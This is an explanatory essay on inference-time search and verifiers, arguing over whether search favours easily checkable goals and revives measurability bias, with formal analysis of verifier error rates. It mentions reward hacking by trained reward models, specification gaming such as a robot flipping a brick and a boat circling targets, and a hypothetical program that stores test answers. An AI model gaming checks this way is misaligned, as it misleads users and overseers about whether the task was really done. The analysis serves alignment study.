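# Inference-time search, verifiers and the advantage of checkable goals

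## Measurable goals, prompted goals and search at inference

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on an enormous body of writing sets its internal numbers. The trained model then replies to a user's request one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computing used to produce the reply rather than to train the model. Users and developers can use very little of it by taking the first answer. They can use much more by drawing many answers and keeping one, letting a scoring program steer the model while it writes, or having the model reason for pages before it gives a final answer.

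Extra computing of this kind improves answers, but unevenly. The gains appear to be largest where a program can check whether an answer is right, as with a Sudoku grid or code that comes with tests. This matters because it recalls an older worry that machine learning advances what people can measure at the expense of what they want. Language models had seemed to relieve that worry, because people could tell them what to do.

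### The worry about measurable goals

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) uses a voter named Bob to illustrate the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work, and build a model that predicts how he will react. Feedback comes quickly, so they can improve by trial and error. It is harder to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, and whether her winning would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick feedback shows whether the help was good. The helper has to understand why a piece of advice would lead to a good outcome, and more attempts can't replace that understanding.

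Persuasion was already the easier goal before computers. Christiano claims that machine learning "will widen the gap" because it lets people try a huge number of strategies, and trying more strategies helps only when there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad. The claim is comparative, and even *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply that doubts the scenario is likely enough to worry about, summarizes it as a prediction of differential progress.

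Christiano then argues that people will try to harness the new power by building proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and that under enough pressure the proxies will stop tracking what people care about. A police force that optimizes for fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security eventually improves those measures by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. For a while, people notice and repair the proxies. As the system grows more complex, the repairs themselves come to depend on trial and error against some other easy measure.

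Measurability bias is the tendency of optimization to advance goals in proportion to how easily and quickly people can measure them. It does damage even if every proxy keeps tracking its goal. Persuasion is easier to measure than honest advice, so it improves faster, and a society with both ends up with relatively more persuasion.

### Goals in plain words

When Christiano wrote, much of the discussion of AI risk assumed reinforcement learning, which trains a program by letting it try actions and using a numerical reward to strengthen the ones that score well. Someone had to write a reward for each goal, and the reward often went wrong. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) describes a 2017 case in which researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom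 face, and it learned to flip the red brick over, which raises the bottom face without stacking anything. In another case, designers rewarded a boat-racing program for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the most direct case that language models escape this trap. They discuss language agents, which are programs built around a language model that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. A user can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" without giving a formula for the height of a brick, and the model uses its general knowledge of bricks, stacking and English to make a sensible plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this point a good deal of weight. They start from another philosopher's estimate of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe through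 loss of control over advanced AI, and calculate that language agents reduce it to about 1.9% on modest assumptions and 0.05% on stronger ones. They chose the size of those reductions themselves, so the figures mainly reflect how confident they were.

People closer to alignment research made similar arguments. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) discussed an old example, the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Barnett observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what he meant rather than what he literally asked, and he did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. He claimed only that writing down what people value had turned out to be easier than expected, and he treated whether a machine would care about those values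 as a separate question.

Seth Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, argued that words should work better than rewards. Teaching an alien the meaning of "kindness" through examples alone, as rewards do, is risky because the alien may learn a similar concept that differs in important ways. If the alien already knows some of our language, we can use the word. Likewise, a model that has learned from human writing already has some representation of kindness, and the prompt only has to select it. Herd conceded that this representation might still differ from ours, or fail in circumstances unlike any the model had encountered.

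That work was about badly specified objectives, but its argument extends easily to measurability bias. A prompted goal is one that a user gives a trained model in ordinary language. "Persuade Bob" and "help Bob think it through" are both prompted goals, and each takes one sentence to state and requires no metric. If the model's competence comes from general training on text, which contains plenty of both salesmanship and good counsel, there is no obvious reason for it to be much better at one than the other.

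This view had weaknesses from the start. Developers also trained chatbots on human ratings, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite evidence that such training makes models tell users what they seem to want to hear. They also foresaw that language agents might struggle with tasks that require experimentation, and that developers would then have a reason to put more resources into reinforcement learning. Developers did so, and they also taught models to experiment during use.

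### How search at inference works

One small programming task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or nothing if there isn't one. The task comes with three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [5, 5, 4] should give 4, and [7] should give nothing. The obvious attempt sorts the list and returns the next-to-last entry, which works on [3, 1, 2] but returns 5 for [5, 5, 4] and crashes on [7].

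Best-of-n is the simplest remedy. A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same request produces different programs on different runs. The user draws n of them, runs a verifier on each (any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer) and keeps the one it prefers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as

y* = argmax V(x, yᵢ), over the candidates y₁, …, yₙ,

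where x is the request and V(x, yᵢ) is the verifier's score for candidate yᵢ. Here V runs the three tests. Suppose one attempt in five is correct. Eight independent attempts then have about an 83% chance of including at least one correct program, a probability known as coverage. But somebody who picks one of the eight at random is back to 20%. The check does all the work of turning the 20 into something near 83, and it acts once, at the end, on finished answers.

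*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) shows how many points a system can lose when choosing among its own answers. It describes o1-ioi, OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition with six problems and a maximum of 600 points. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask but could submit only 50 per problem. To choose them, it generated random test inputs, grouped programs whose outputs agreed, and ranked the groups using the public tests and a learned scoring function. This earned 213 points, against an average of 156 for 50 submissions picked at random. When OpenAI later lifted the limit and submitted all 10,000, the contest's own grader replaced the system's selection method, and the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal line. The extra 149 points came from programs that the system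 had already written but failed to select.

Verifier-guided search checks an answer while it is still being written. The model proposes possible next steps, a verifier scores each unfinished answer, and the search drops weak branches before they use more computing. On the small task, the model might propose three openings: sort the list straight away, remove duplicates first, or keep track of the two largest values while reading through. Say the verifier gives them 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. A beam search of width two, which keeps the best two branches at every step, drops the immediate sort and extends the others. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses each step's score to estimate the probability that the step is right given that all earlier steps were, so the scores multiply. Suppose the next step scores 0.5 on the branch that removes duplicates and 0.9 on the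 branch that tracks the two largest values. Their totals become 0.45 and 0.72, so the second branch moves ahead.

This method can reach answers that the model would almost never produce in one attempt, which best-of-n can't do at any reasonable n. But it requires repeated judgments of incomplete work, and half a function will not run. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), a paper on translating code between programming languages, handles this by running compilers, type checkers and tests at structural boundaries, points where a piece of the program is complete enough to examine. Elsewhere the verifier is usually a trained model, and its mistakes compound, because the search permanently discards a good branch that is scored too low and puts all its later effort into a bad one that is scored too high. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a wider search can even make results worse, since picking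 the highest of many noisy scores favours those that are too high by luck.

A step can also be correct without bringing the solution any closer, like restating the problem. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore trained a separate predictor of whether an unfinished solution would reach the correct answer. From each partial solution in their training data, they sampled ten continuations and recorded what fraction reached the known correct answer. Training therefore required thousands of known answers, although the predictor needs none when it is used. How much the added complexity helps depends on the time budget. In the coding experiments of *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), best-of-n did better when time was short, and a more elaborate tree search overtook it as the time budget grew.

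Long reasoning moves the search into the model's own text, as one continuous train of thought with no outside program managing branches. On the small task, the model drafts the sorting version, works through [5, 5, 4] by hand, gets 5 where it should get 4, writes that duplicates are the problem, and starts again. If it has access to a code tool, it can run the draft instead of tracing it. OpenAI's o3, a later system than o1-ioi, often wrote a slow but simple program alongside its fast one and compared their outputs, though nobody had designed that routine for it. With 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored 396 points on the same Olympiad problems without the elaborate selection procedure. OpenAI generated 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation.

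A model can reason at length without a verifier at inference, and it will write "wait, that's wrong" about a poem as readily as about a sum. But it learns to check and backtrack mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the final answer supplies the reward. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such methods as a common part of how developers finish training their models.

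The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave an unusually open account of the process. For each question, its model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A rule then compared each one with the known result, or a compiler ran it against test cases. The training procedure scores every answer relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets +1.73, each wrong one −0.58, and training makes whatever reasoning led to the correct ones more likely. (If all 16 are right, or all wrong, there is nothing to learn from.) Nobody showed the model how to verify or reconsider. Over the course of training its answers grew longer, it began to do both, and its average score on a well-known mathematics competition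 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek avoided using reward models, which are trained on ratings to score answers, for this kind of reasoning. In its experience they invited reward hacking, where scores rise without the answers improving. It had to use them for general requests, where no rule could decide. In the last reinforcement-learning stage of the finished R1 model, it used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure risked the same problem. This is one company's method from early 2025, but it shows the bias at work in training, since the checkable material could be optimized much further before problems appeared.

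### From checkable to open-ended

A checkable task is one whose success a program can decide quickly and cheaply. An open-ended task is one whose success depends on judgment, with no agreed automatic test. Most work lies somewhere between. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, supplies several of the following examples, which run roughly from the checkable end to the open one:

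- A completed Sudoku. A program checks every row, column and box in an instant.
- A competition mathematics problem. With the answer key, checking is trivial. Without it, checking can take as long as solving.
- The second-largest-value function. Tests run at once, but they only speak for the inputs they cover.
- A large website. A layperson can soon tell whether it works; whether it is pleasant to use is partly taste.
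- A factual essay. Each claim is true or false, but checking them all may take longer than writing the essay did.
- A new diet. Anybody can propose one in a sentence, and finding out whether it is good for people takes years.
- Advice to Bob about his vote. Years could pass and sensible people would still disagree about whether it was good advice.

The order is rough because tasks differ in several ways at once. Wei lists five that matter: agreement on what counts as good, speed of checking, the ability to check many answers in parallel, low noise, and a graded score instead of pass or fail. The diet example has a true answer, but checking it is very slow. A short poem takes a minute to read, though people may never agree on how good it is. A task also becomes easier to check when somebody writes an answer key or a thorough set of tests, which only has to be done once.

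According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As evidence, he notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But by his own account, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so the solved benchmarks provide very little evidence for or against the law on open-ended tasks.

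Direct reports from that end are scarcer and harder to interpret. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, wrote that his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite devoting much of a year's research on supervising models to them. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning. If so, a better verifier would not help much, because extra reasoning would produce few better answers for it to select. The alternative is that better answers are among the candidates but nothing can reliably pick them out, as with o1-ioi's missing 149 points.

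The question is therefore whether search at inference helps more when the result is easier to check, and for which of these reasons. If it does, the bias that Christiano described may still affect a goal stated in plain words, because the verifier applies a metric even though nobody wrote one into the goal.

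## The argument that inference-time search brings the bias back

The argument that search at inference restores measurability bias has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Extra computing at inference improves answers in two ways. Either something selects the best of several candidates, or the model checks and repairs its own work.
2. Both work better where success is easier to check.
3. Users and firms spend inference-time compute where it pays.
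4. So goals that are easy to check advance faster than other goals, even though people state all of them in plain words.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because it requires the selection and correction described in premise 1 to account for most of the benefit of extra computing, and they may not. Suppose a model writes two pages of notes before advising Bob about his vote, and brings up a school-funding proposal that it would otherwise have left out. The advice gets better even though nobody selected anything and the model corrected no mistake. If long reasoning mostly helps in this way, open-ended tasks could gain as much from it as mathematics does.

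Premise 2 is a factual claim that experiments can test, but "easier to check" is ambiguous. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes problems that anyone can check at the moment of use, such as code that comes with tests, from problems like those in competition mathematics, where the developer has answer keys for similar problems but the user has none for this one. Selecting among candidates requires a check at the moment of use. Self-checking may not require one, because a model can carry over habits it learned on problems with answer keys. Kim also notes that some parts of a problem may be checkable. A model could look up every date and quotation in an essay, and search would then improve those details but not the essay's reasoning, so the bias would appear within a single answer.

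Premise 3 is the weakest. The tasks where extra computing raises accuracy most may not be the ones where a better answer is worth most. A company considering a merger might pay $10,000 for slightly better advice and nothing for a better Sudoku solver. Returns on checkable tasks also diminish. With the second-largest-value function, where one attempt in five was correct, the first eight attempts bring most of the possible gain, and going from 16 to 32 adds less than three percentage points. A sensible user would then spend the next dollar elsewhere, perhaps on a harder checkable task or on advice, so uneven returns at the start don't guarantee that the gap will keep widening.

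### Three different conclusions

"Advance faster" can cover several outcomes that people often run together:

- (a) Uneven competence. The system tries equally hard at both kinds of goal and succeeds more often at the checkable ones. A shop owner asks for a faster checkout page and for advice on opening a second shop, and gets an excellent page and so-so advice.
- (b) Substitution. The system satisfies the check in place of the request. Asked for a function that finds the second-largest value in a list, it writes a program that merely stores the answers to the three tests.
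- (c) Allocation. People hand over the goals they can check. The shop owner lets AI agents run the checkout page and the advertising, while the question of the second shop waits for a free evening.

Premises 1 and 2 support uneven competence, and premise 3 can make it more uneven. Allocation follows if people delegate goals for the same reason they spend computing on them, which is that it works. But allocation could happen even if a system were equally good at everything, because a manager who can't tell good advice from bad has little reason to rely on an adviser, even an excellent one.

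Substitution doesn't follow from the premises. It also requires that some answers pass the check without meeting the request, and that the search finds them. If the check were perfect, competence could still be very uneven without any substitution.

Christiano's story uses all of these at different points. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) emphasizes that people give more and more influence to the systems that optimize their proxies, and can't take it back by the time the proxies fail. Uneven competence starts this process, allocation shifts influence to those systems, and substitution makes the proxies harmful.

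In that version, though, people themselves replace the goals with proxies. They do this because they have no other way to apply machine learning to crime or legislation, and prompted goals were supposed to make it unnecessary. If search brings back only uneven competence and allocation, it reproduces only part of that account. That part is enough for persuasion to outgrow honest advice, but not for a police force to suppress complaints to improve its numbers, which also requires replacing the goal with a proxy.

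### Practice, search and the cost of an answer

The best-known arguments for premise 2 are mostly about training. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei explains his "verifier's law" by saying that neural networks learn most when they can make many small adjustments, each guided by plenty of information about what worked. That explanation doesn't apply to best-of-n, which doesn't adjust the model.

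Wei's main example comes closer to search at inference. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the good ones. One problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Researchers only want the answer to this one unsolved problem, so they don't have their usual worry that a program has learned its practice problems too narrowly and will fail on new ones. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets his five conditions for easy checking.

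Those conditions matter differently at inference. A fast and accurate pass-or-fail test is enough to pick one of a thousand finished programs. A search that builds on partial successes also needs a graded score, because it has to rank a slightly smaller hexagon above a larger one long before it finds the smallest. So premise 2 is also plausible for search, but for different reasons.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, emphasizes practice in *Verifiability*. He argues that, around 1980, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether somebody could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with bookkeeping. For neural networks, he argues, the best predictor is whether somebody can verify the result, because then the network can practise. To do so, it must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. For other tasks,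 networks have to rely on imitation or on what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization".

On this account, prompts freed users from having to specify a task in detail but didn't change the need to verify it. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and, more surprisingly, the time people spend watching videos. Viewing time is much closer to Christiano's worry than Sudoku is, because a company can measure it to the second for millions of people but has no comparable measure of whether the viewing did them any good.

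Karpathy later qualified the claim. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that he said in a 2026 talk that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines the order. He also said that capability depends on what AI companies choose to put into training, citing the jump in chess ability between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chess was equally easy to check before and after that jump, so some of the advantage of checkable tasks may come from the companies' choices. But companies may choose those tasks partly because they are easy to train on.

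In *How well does RL scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought. The improvement is much smaller when the length of the answer is held fixed. Using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, Ord estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. He concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require models to write far more reasoning per answer.

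If Ord is right, premise 3 matters more than it used to. A developer pays for training once, and every user of the model benefits, including those who want advice. But somebody has to pay for long reasoning with each answer, so somebody has to decide which questions are worth the expense. Ord also expected slower progress as a result. Figures that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026 show no slowdown. That is evidence against his forecast, but we can infer little from it about how the gains divide between training and inference.

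### Whether the gains spread

Along with those figures, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that "every capability we can measure" has followed the same upward curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. This challenges the whole argument, because if gains spread that evenly, premise 2 is either false or unimportant in practice.

The evidence is weaker than the claim, because Anthropic uses "open-ended" to mean tasks without a clear specification. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its model Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging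 option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The request was vague, but the result was easy to check because the jobs either crashed or ran. Success of this sort is good evidence that people can state goals in plain words, but much weaker evidence about goals whose success nobody can readily check.

Anthropic tested models' research judgment by picking 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour and asking various models what they would have done next. A judge model that could see how the session turned out compared each suggestion with the human's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. The company cautions that this isn't a fair comparison of people and models, because it chose moments where the human had room for improvement. The results suggest that models'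 judgment is improving, at least in cases where it later becomes clear who was right.

Over roughly the same period, Claude went from making a piece of code run about 3 times as fast as the original, in May 2025, to about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A speedup can't be converted into a share of comparisons won, so these figures don't show that the coding advance was bigger, even though it sounds much bigger. Concluding that checkable goals advance "faster" requires a common scale. One option is to keep the model fixed, add computing power, and measure how much of the gap to an expert's answer it closes on each task, though somebody would still have to grade the open-ended answers.

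Tom Reed, a critic of the idea that runaway AI progress can happen inside a data center, is much less optimistic about spread. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models become good at what they get to practise, and that for most work the material for practice doesn't exist. Reed's example is the card game Dominion. A model can learn from plenty of written strategy advice, but learning to produce advice that looks good is different from learning to win. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

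Reed proposes using AI throughout the economy, where real-world results can be used to correct it. That would help with drone design or running a warehouse. But the tests he trusts most are "the voter, the customer, the economy, and the bottom line", and votes are exactly what the people trying to persuade Bob can measure. Replacing an artificial score with real-world feedback can therefore still reward persuasion over good advice.

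Gains on checkable tasks may spread only partly to other tasks, an outcome between Anthropic's even curve and Reed's patchwork. That would be enough to make competence uneven. People who care about open-ended goals would still benefit from progress on checkable ones, but less than people who care about the checkable goals.

### The objection from history

The 2019 reply *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* asks why AI should differ from earlier inventions that were also good at some things and bad at others. It tells the story of George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s as a practical method for finding the cheapest or best plan under a set of constraints. Dantzig tried it on his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called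 for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

People do often try a new tool on everything, notice where it fails and stop. But Dantzig could easily see that 500 gallons of vinegar was wrong, and he was free to ignore the plan. His diet was hard to put into a formula but very easy for a person to judge. His case is reassuring about substitution when the results are that absurd. It is less reassuring about a diet that looks sensible but shortens people's lives, or about advice to Bob. It also has little bearing on uneven competence, where nothing visibly goes wrong and one kind of work improves more slowly.

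The reply has two further objections. The first is that its author saw no particular sign of the scenario by the end of the 2010s, even though machine learning was already in wide use. This was a fair point then, but it predates the systems discussed here. The second is that ease of measurement is only one of many things that might make progress uneven. For instance, a country's economic output is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from, so a lack of data could hold back progress even on an easily measured task.

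Search at inference weakens that last objection. A general model can make a thousand attempts at a problem without a data set for it, as long as something can tell the good attempts from the bad. The ability to check attempts matters more for this kind of search than examples do, so there is now a better reason to single out that ability than there was in 2019.

### When uneven progress does harm

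Perhaps the most natural response to all this is that progress is always uneven. Medicine learned to treat infections long before it could do much about back pain, and people with bad backs were no worse off for antibiotics. To get from uneven progress to harm, the argument needs another premise:

5. Some of the goals that lag are ones that keep the fast-moving goals in check.

Persuasion and honest advice fit this description. A better Sudoku solver doesn't harm Bob, but he may be worse off if people who want his vote get better at persuasion while his ability to think a question through, which is his main protection against them, stays the same.

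Competition for limited resources can also do harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth mathematically models a planner who improves only some of the things that matter. In his example, total value is the sum of happiness and beauty. Because resources are limited, beyond some point more of one requires less of the other. A planner who can measure only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If the world began with 3 units of each, total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, total value rises from 4 to about 4.25. Optimizing only some of what matters can thus leave people better off if they started with little, but worse off if they already had a decent amount of both.

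Neth's planner pushes as far as the constraints allow, but best-of-n doesn't necessarily do so. Choosing a program that passes the tests yields less readable code only if the passing candidates tend to be less readable than the others. The model wrote all the candidates in response to the user's words, so they may share good qualities that the tests don't check. Neth's result applies more naturally to allocation, where a firm moves money and staff towards whatever it can measure.

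A harmful imbalance might be temporary if people notice it and respond, but Clarke gives several reasons why they might not. A company that gives up a profitable system falls behind its competitors. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back. And when all the clear numbers are rising, critics may have only a vague sense that something is wrong. He describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge their officers. In one year, by his account, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke thinks the pressure to improve the numbers may have left cities less safe than they would have been without it. But he judges that the pressure on academics to publish, another case of people chasing an easy measure, plausibly does more good than harm.

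Software is a more recent example of a check that lags. Good code has to work, and other engineers have to understand it well enough to review it properly. Anthropic considers the evidence on working code clear. Its staff don't fully agree on overall quality, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If they are right, the gap lasted months rather than decades. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. But Claude now reviews code too, and Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

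The search that makes oversight necessary may therefore also improve it, at least where the oversight can itself be checked. Developers can train a program to review code by planting bugs, because they know where the bugs are. They can't use this method to train a program to judge whether the company should have built the product, because nobody has a known right answer to check the judgment against.

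## Theory: why choosing among many answers depends on the check

The argument that search at inference favours checkable goals depends on selection among answers working better when success is easier to check. A short calculation shows how much better it works, and also that one kind of error in the check matters far more than the other.

### The success formula

Suppose a model gets a certain problem right with probability p, and a user draws N independent answers. All N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so coverage, the probability that at least one is right, is

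1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.10, coverage is 65% after ten draws and more than 99.9% after a hundred. A user who could always recognize a right answer would succeed at those rates.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Say that a verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f, its false acceptance rate. The user submits one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if there aren't any. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how often this user succeeds. In plain steps:

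1. The chance that a single draw is right and the verifier accepts it is a = tp.
2. The chance that the verifier accepts a single draw, right or wrong, is s = a + f(1 − p).
3. The answers arrive in no particular order, so picking at random among the accepted ones is as good as taking the first. For draw number i to be the first accepted answer and also right, the verifier must reject i − 1 draws and then accept a right one. The chance of that is (1 − s)^(i − 1) × a.
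4. Adding these chances for i = 1 to N gives a geometric series, which sums to

S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor in brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right. Drawing more answers doesn't change this share, so success can never rise above a/s, which is called the precision ceiling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already shown in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a verifier that accepts any wrong answers limits accuracy in this way, whatever the compute budget.

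Take p = 0.10 and t = 0.95, and compare a strict check that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand with a loose one that accepts one in five:

| Draws | Coverage | Success, strict check (f = 0.001) | Success, loose check (f = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 27% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 63% | 33% |
| 30 | 96% | 94% | 35% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 35% |

With one draw the two checks do equally well, and with three the difference is small. By the tenth draw, further draws would add almost nothing with the loose check but would still improve the results a lot with the strict one. In this model, a checkable goal is therefore an advantage mainly in searches that draw many answers.

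The loose check also produces many more confident mistakes. With one draw, the user usually submits nothing and submits a wrong answer 18% of the time. With a hundred draws, the rate of wrong answers rises to 65%. With the strict check, it stays below 1%.

### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted answers, the odds of right to wrong are

(p / (1 − p)) × (t / f).

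Before any check, the odds in the example are 1 to 9. The strict check multiplies them by 950 and the loose one by 4.75.

Rejecting right answers does little damage. If the strict check rejected half of all right answers, its success rate after a hundred draws would still be about 98%, because the user can usually draw another right answer. The procedure has no similar way to make up for accepting wrong answers.

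The odds also depend on p, so whether a check is strict enough depends on how hard the problem is for the model. With the same loose check, a model that is right 60% of the time has a ceiling of 88%, good enough for many purposes. With the strict check, a model that is right once in a thousand attempts has a ceiling of only 49%, because false acceptances are about as common as real successes. A proof checker has a false acceptance rate close to zero, so it can pick out a correct proof that the model finds once in a million attempts, provided the search can run that many. If f were one in a thousand, nearly everything the search returned on such a problem would be wrong.

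The same arithmetic gives a reason to distrust answers that pass a check only after many failures. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, considers this case. The chance that such an answer is wrong is roughly f divided by the share of answers that pass. At f = 0.001, this is about 1% when one answer in ten passes and about 10% when one in a hundred does. When human experts re-examined answers of this kind, the proportion of false passes rose with the number of attempts.

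Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible result in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* by treating selection as moving probability from the answers a model tends to give towards the right ones. If the user keeps drawing until the verifier accepts an answer, the improvement over a single unchecked answer is proportional to t − f. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate therefore adds nothing, however long the search runs. The average number of draws needed to get an acceptance is 1/s, which is about ten for the strict check above and fewer than four for the loose one. The loose check therefore looks more efficient if only the speed of the search is measured.

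### When problems differ in difficulty

So far, p has been the same for every problem. Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how much search will help. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has an average accuracy of 27% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Iyengar gets 61% using the measured solve rate for each problem. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and most of the extra tries go to problems it would have solved anyway.

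Mixed difficulty also changes how quickly coverage rises. If all problems were equally hard, halving the number of unsolved problems would always take the same number of extra draws. With enough very hard problems, each halving requires multiplying the total number of draws by a fixed factor, so it takes more extra draws than the last.

A mix of easy and hard problems also explains how extra attempts can do harm. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrong answers carry a penalty. The first few attempts settle most of the easy problems, so later acceptances come increasingly from hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. The formula with a single p can't produce this shift from benefit to harm, because its ratio of right to wrong submissions is the same at every N.

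The verifier's errors can also be spread unevenly across problems. Suppose f averages 0.20 because the check accepts every wrong answer on one problem in five and none on the others. With p and t as before, the ceiling is then 82%, compared with 35% if the same errors were spread evenly. A verifier's average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how accurate search with it can become.

Running a loose check several times and taking a majority helps only if the errors differ from one run to the next. Iyengar gives an example in which a model is right 40% of the time, and 60% of its wrong answers are plausible enough that each run of the judge accepts them with probability 0.75. A majority of many runs accepts those answers almost every time, so the ceiling falls from 56% with one run to 50% with many.

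Users without a verifier can also take a vote, submitting the answer the model gives most often. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that, with enough draws, a vote succeeds on exactly those problems where the model's most common answer is right. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time, the vote will succeed if its wrong numbers are scattered, but fail if it gives one particular wrong number 40% of the time. Coverage approaches 100% in both cases. Voting also requires answers that can match. Two independent essays on Bob's vote will almost never be identical, so somebody would first have to decide which essays give the same advice.

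### Taking the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user submits the top-scoring answer. Whether this is safer than choosing at random among all answers above a threshold depends on how reliable the very highest scores are, and those scores are rare and hard to study.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between two champions, the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The best of n draws from a bell curve scores roughly

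μ + σ√(2 log n),

where log is the natural logarithm. The mean counts once, but the spread counts more and more as n grows. So if wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, right answers win small contests and wrong ones win large ones. Accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The two champions draw level at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

For instance, suppose right answers average 7 points with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. Among ten draws, the best right answer scores about 9.1 and the best wrong one about 8.3. The two scores are equal, at 10 points, after about 90 draws. By 10,000 draws, the best wrong answer is ahead by more than a point. Like the formula for n*, these figures ignore any difference between the numbers of right and wrong answers. The crossing point is very sensitive to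 the gap in averages, which is 3 points here. It moves to about 3,000 draws if the gap is 4 points and to about 7 if the gap is 2.

A scorer can therefore pass an ordinary test and still fail in a long search. A test on pairs of answers measures how often a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Whenever that happens more than half the time, going from one draw to two improves accuracy, but the test result is almost useless for predicting the accuracy of the best of 10,000. Accuracy can also fall at first and recover with more draws if right answers have a lower average score than wrong ones but a wider spread.

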